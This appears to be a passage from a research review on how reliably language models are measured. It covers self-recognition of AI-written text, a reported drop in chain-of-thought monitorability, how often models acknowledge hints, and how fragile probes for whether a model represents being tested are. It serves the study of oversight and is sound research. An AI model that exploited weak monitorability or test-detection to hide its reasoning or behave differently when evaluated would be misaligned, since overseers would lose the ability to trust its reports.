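The smallest model, like many of the open models, got the order backwards, while the largest usually got it right. But none of the four judged more than 16% of the AI messages to be AI-written. So whether the result from small models carries over depends on whether we look at the models' verdicts or their confidence.

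There is no general correction for model size. Larger models are more sensitive to their own text, but in Young's study size explained only about 7% of the variation in how often models acknowledged hints. Newer models may also behave differently for reasons other than size. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Monitorability is how well an observer can understand a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. The acknowledgement rates from 2025 may therefore overstate how often this model acknowledges hints.

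Researchers can repeat most input–output experiments on a new commercial model within days. In their work on peptides, Zhao and colleagues found that inverted labels still have large effects in recent commercial models. Findings about models' internal states are harder to update, because outside researchers usually can't inspect those states in the leading commercial systems.

### Measurements inside the model have similar limits

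Probes depend on the prompts researchers use to build them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes that are supposed to detect whether a model represents being tested. Researchers build them by subtracting the average internal state for prompts that look like ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test. This gives a direction, much as Armstrong's subtraction did for Yes and No, and researchers score it by how well it separates new prompts of the two kinds.

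Noël wrote six wordings for each kind of prompt and tested all 36 pairs on the same tasks. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the pair of wordings. A correlation across four models can easily vary by chance, but each pair gave much the same trend when Noël scored it on separate halves of the test items. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative trends.

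The directions also differed between pairs of wordings. On a scale where 1 means identical, two directions built from the same pair but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Patching results can be just as specific to a prompt. In Armstrong's study, the effect of the ten attention heads reversed under another system prompt.

Testing more items does little to fix this. Noël estimates how reliably such scores rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.018 for a study with one pair of wordings. Unlimited test items would raise that only to 0.021, whereas unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.
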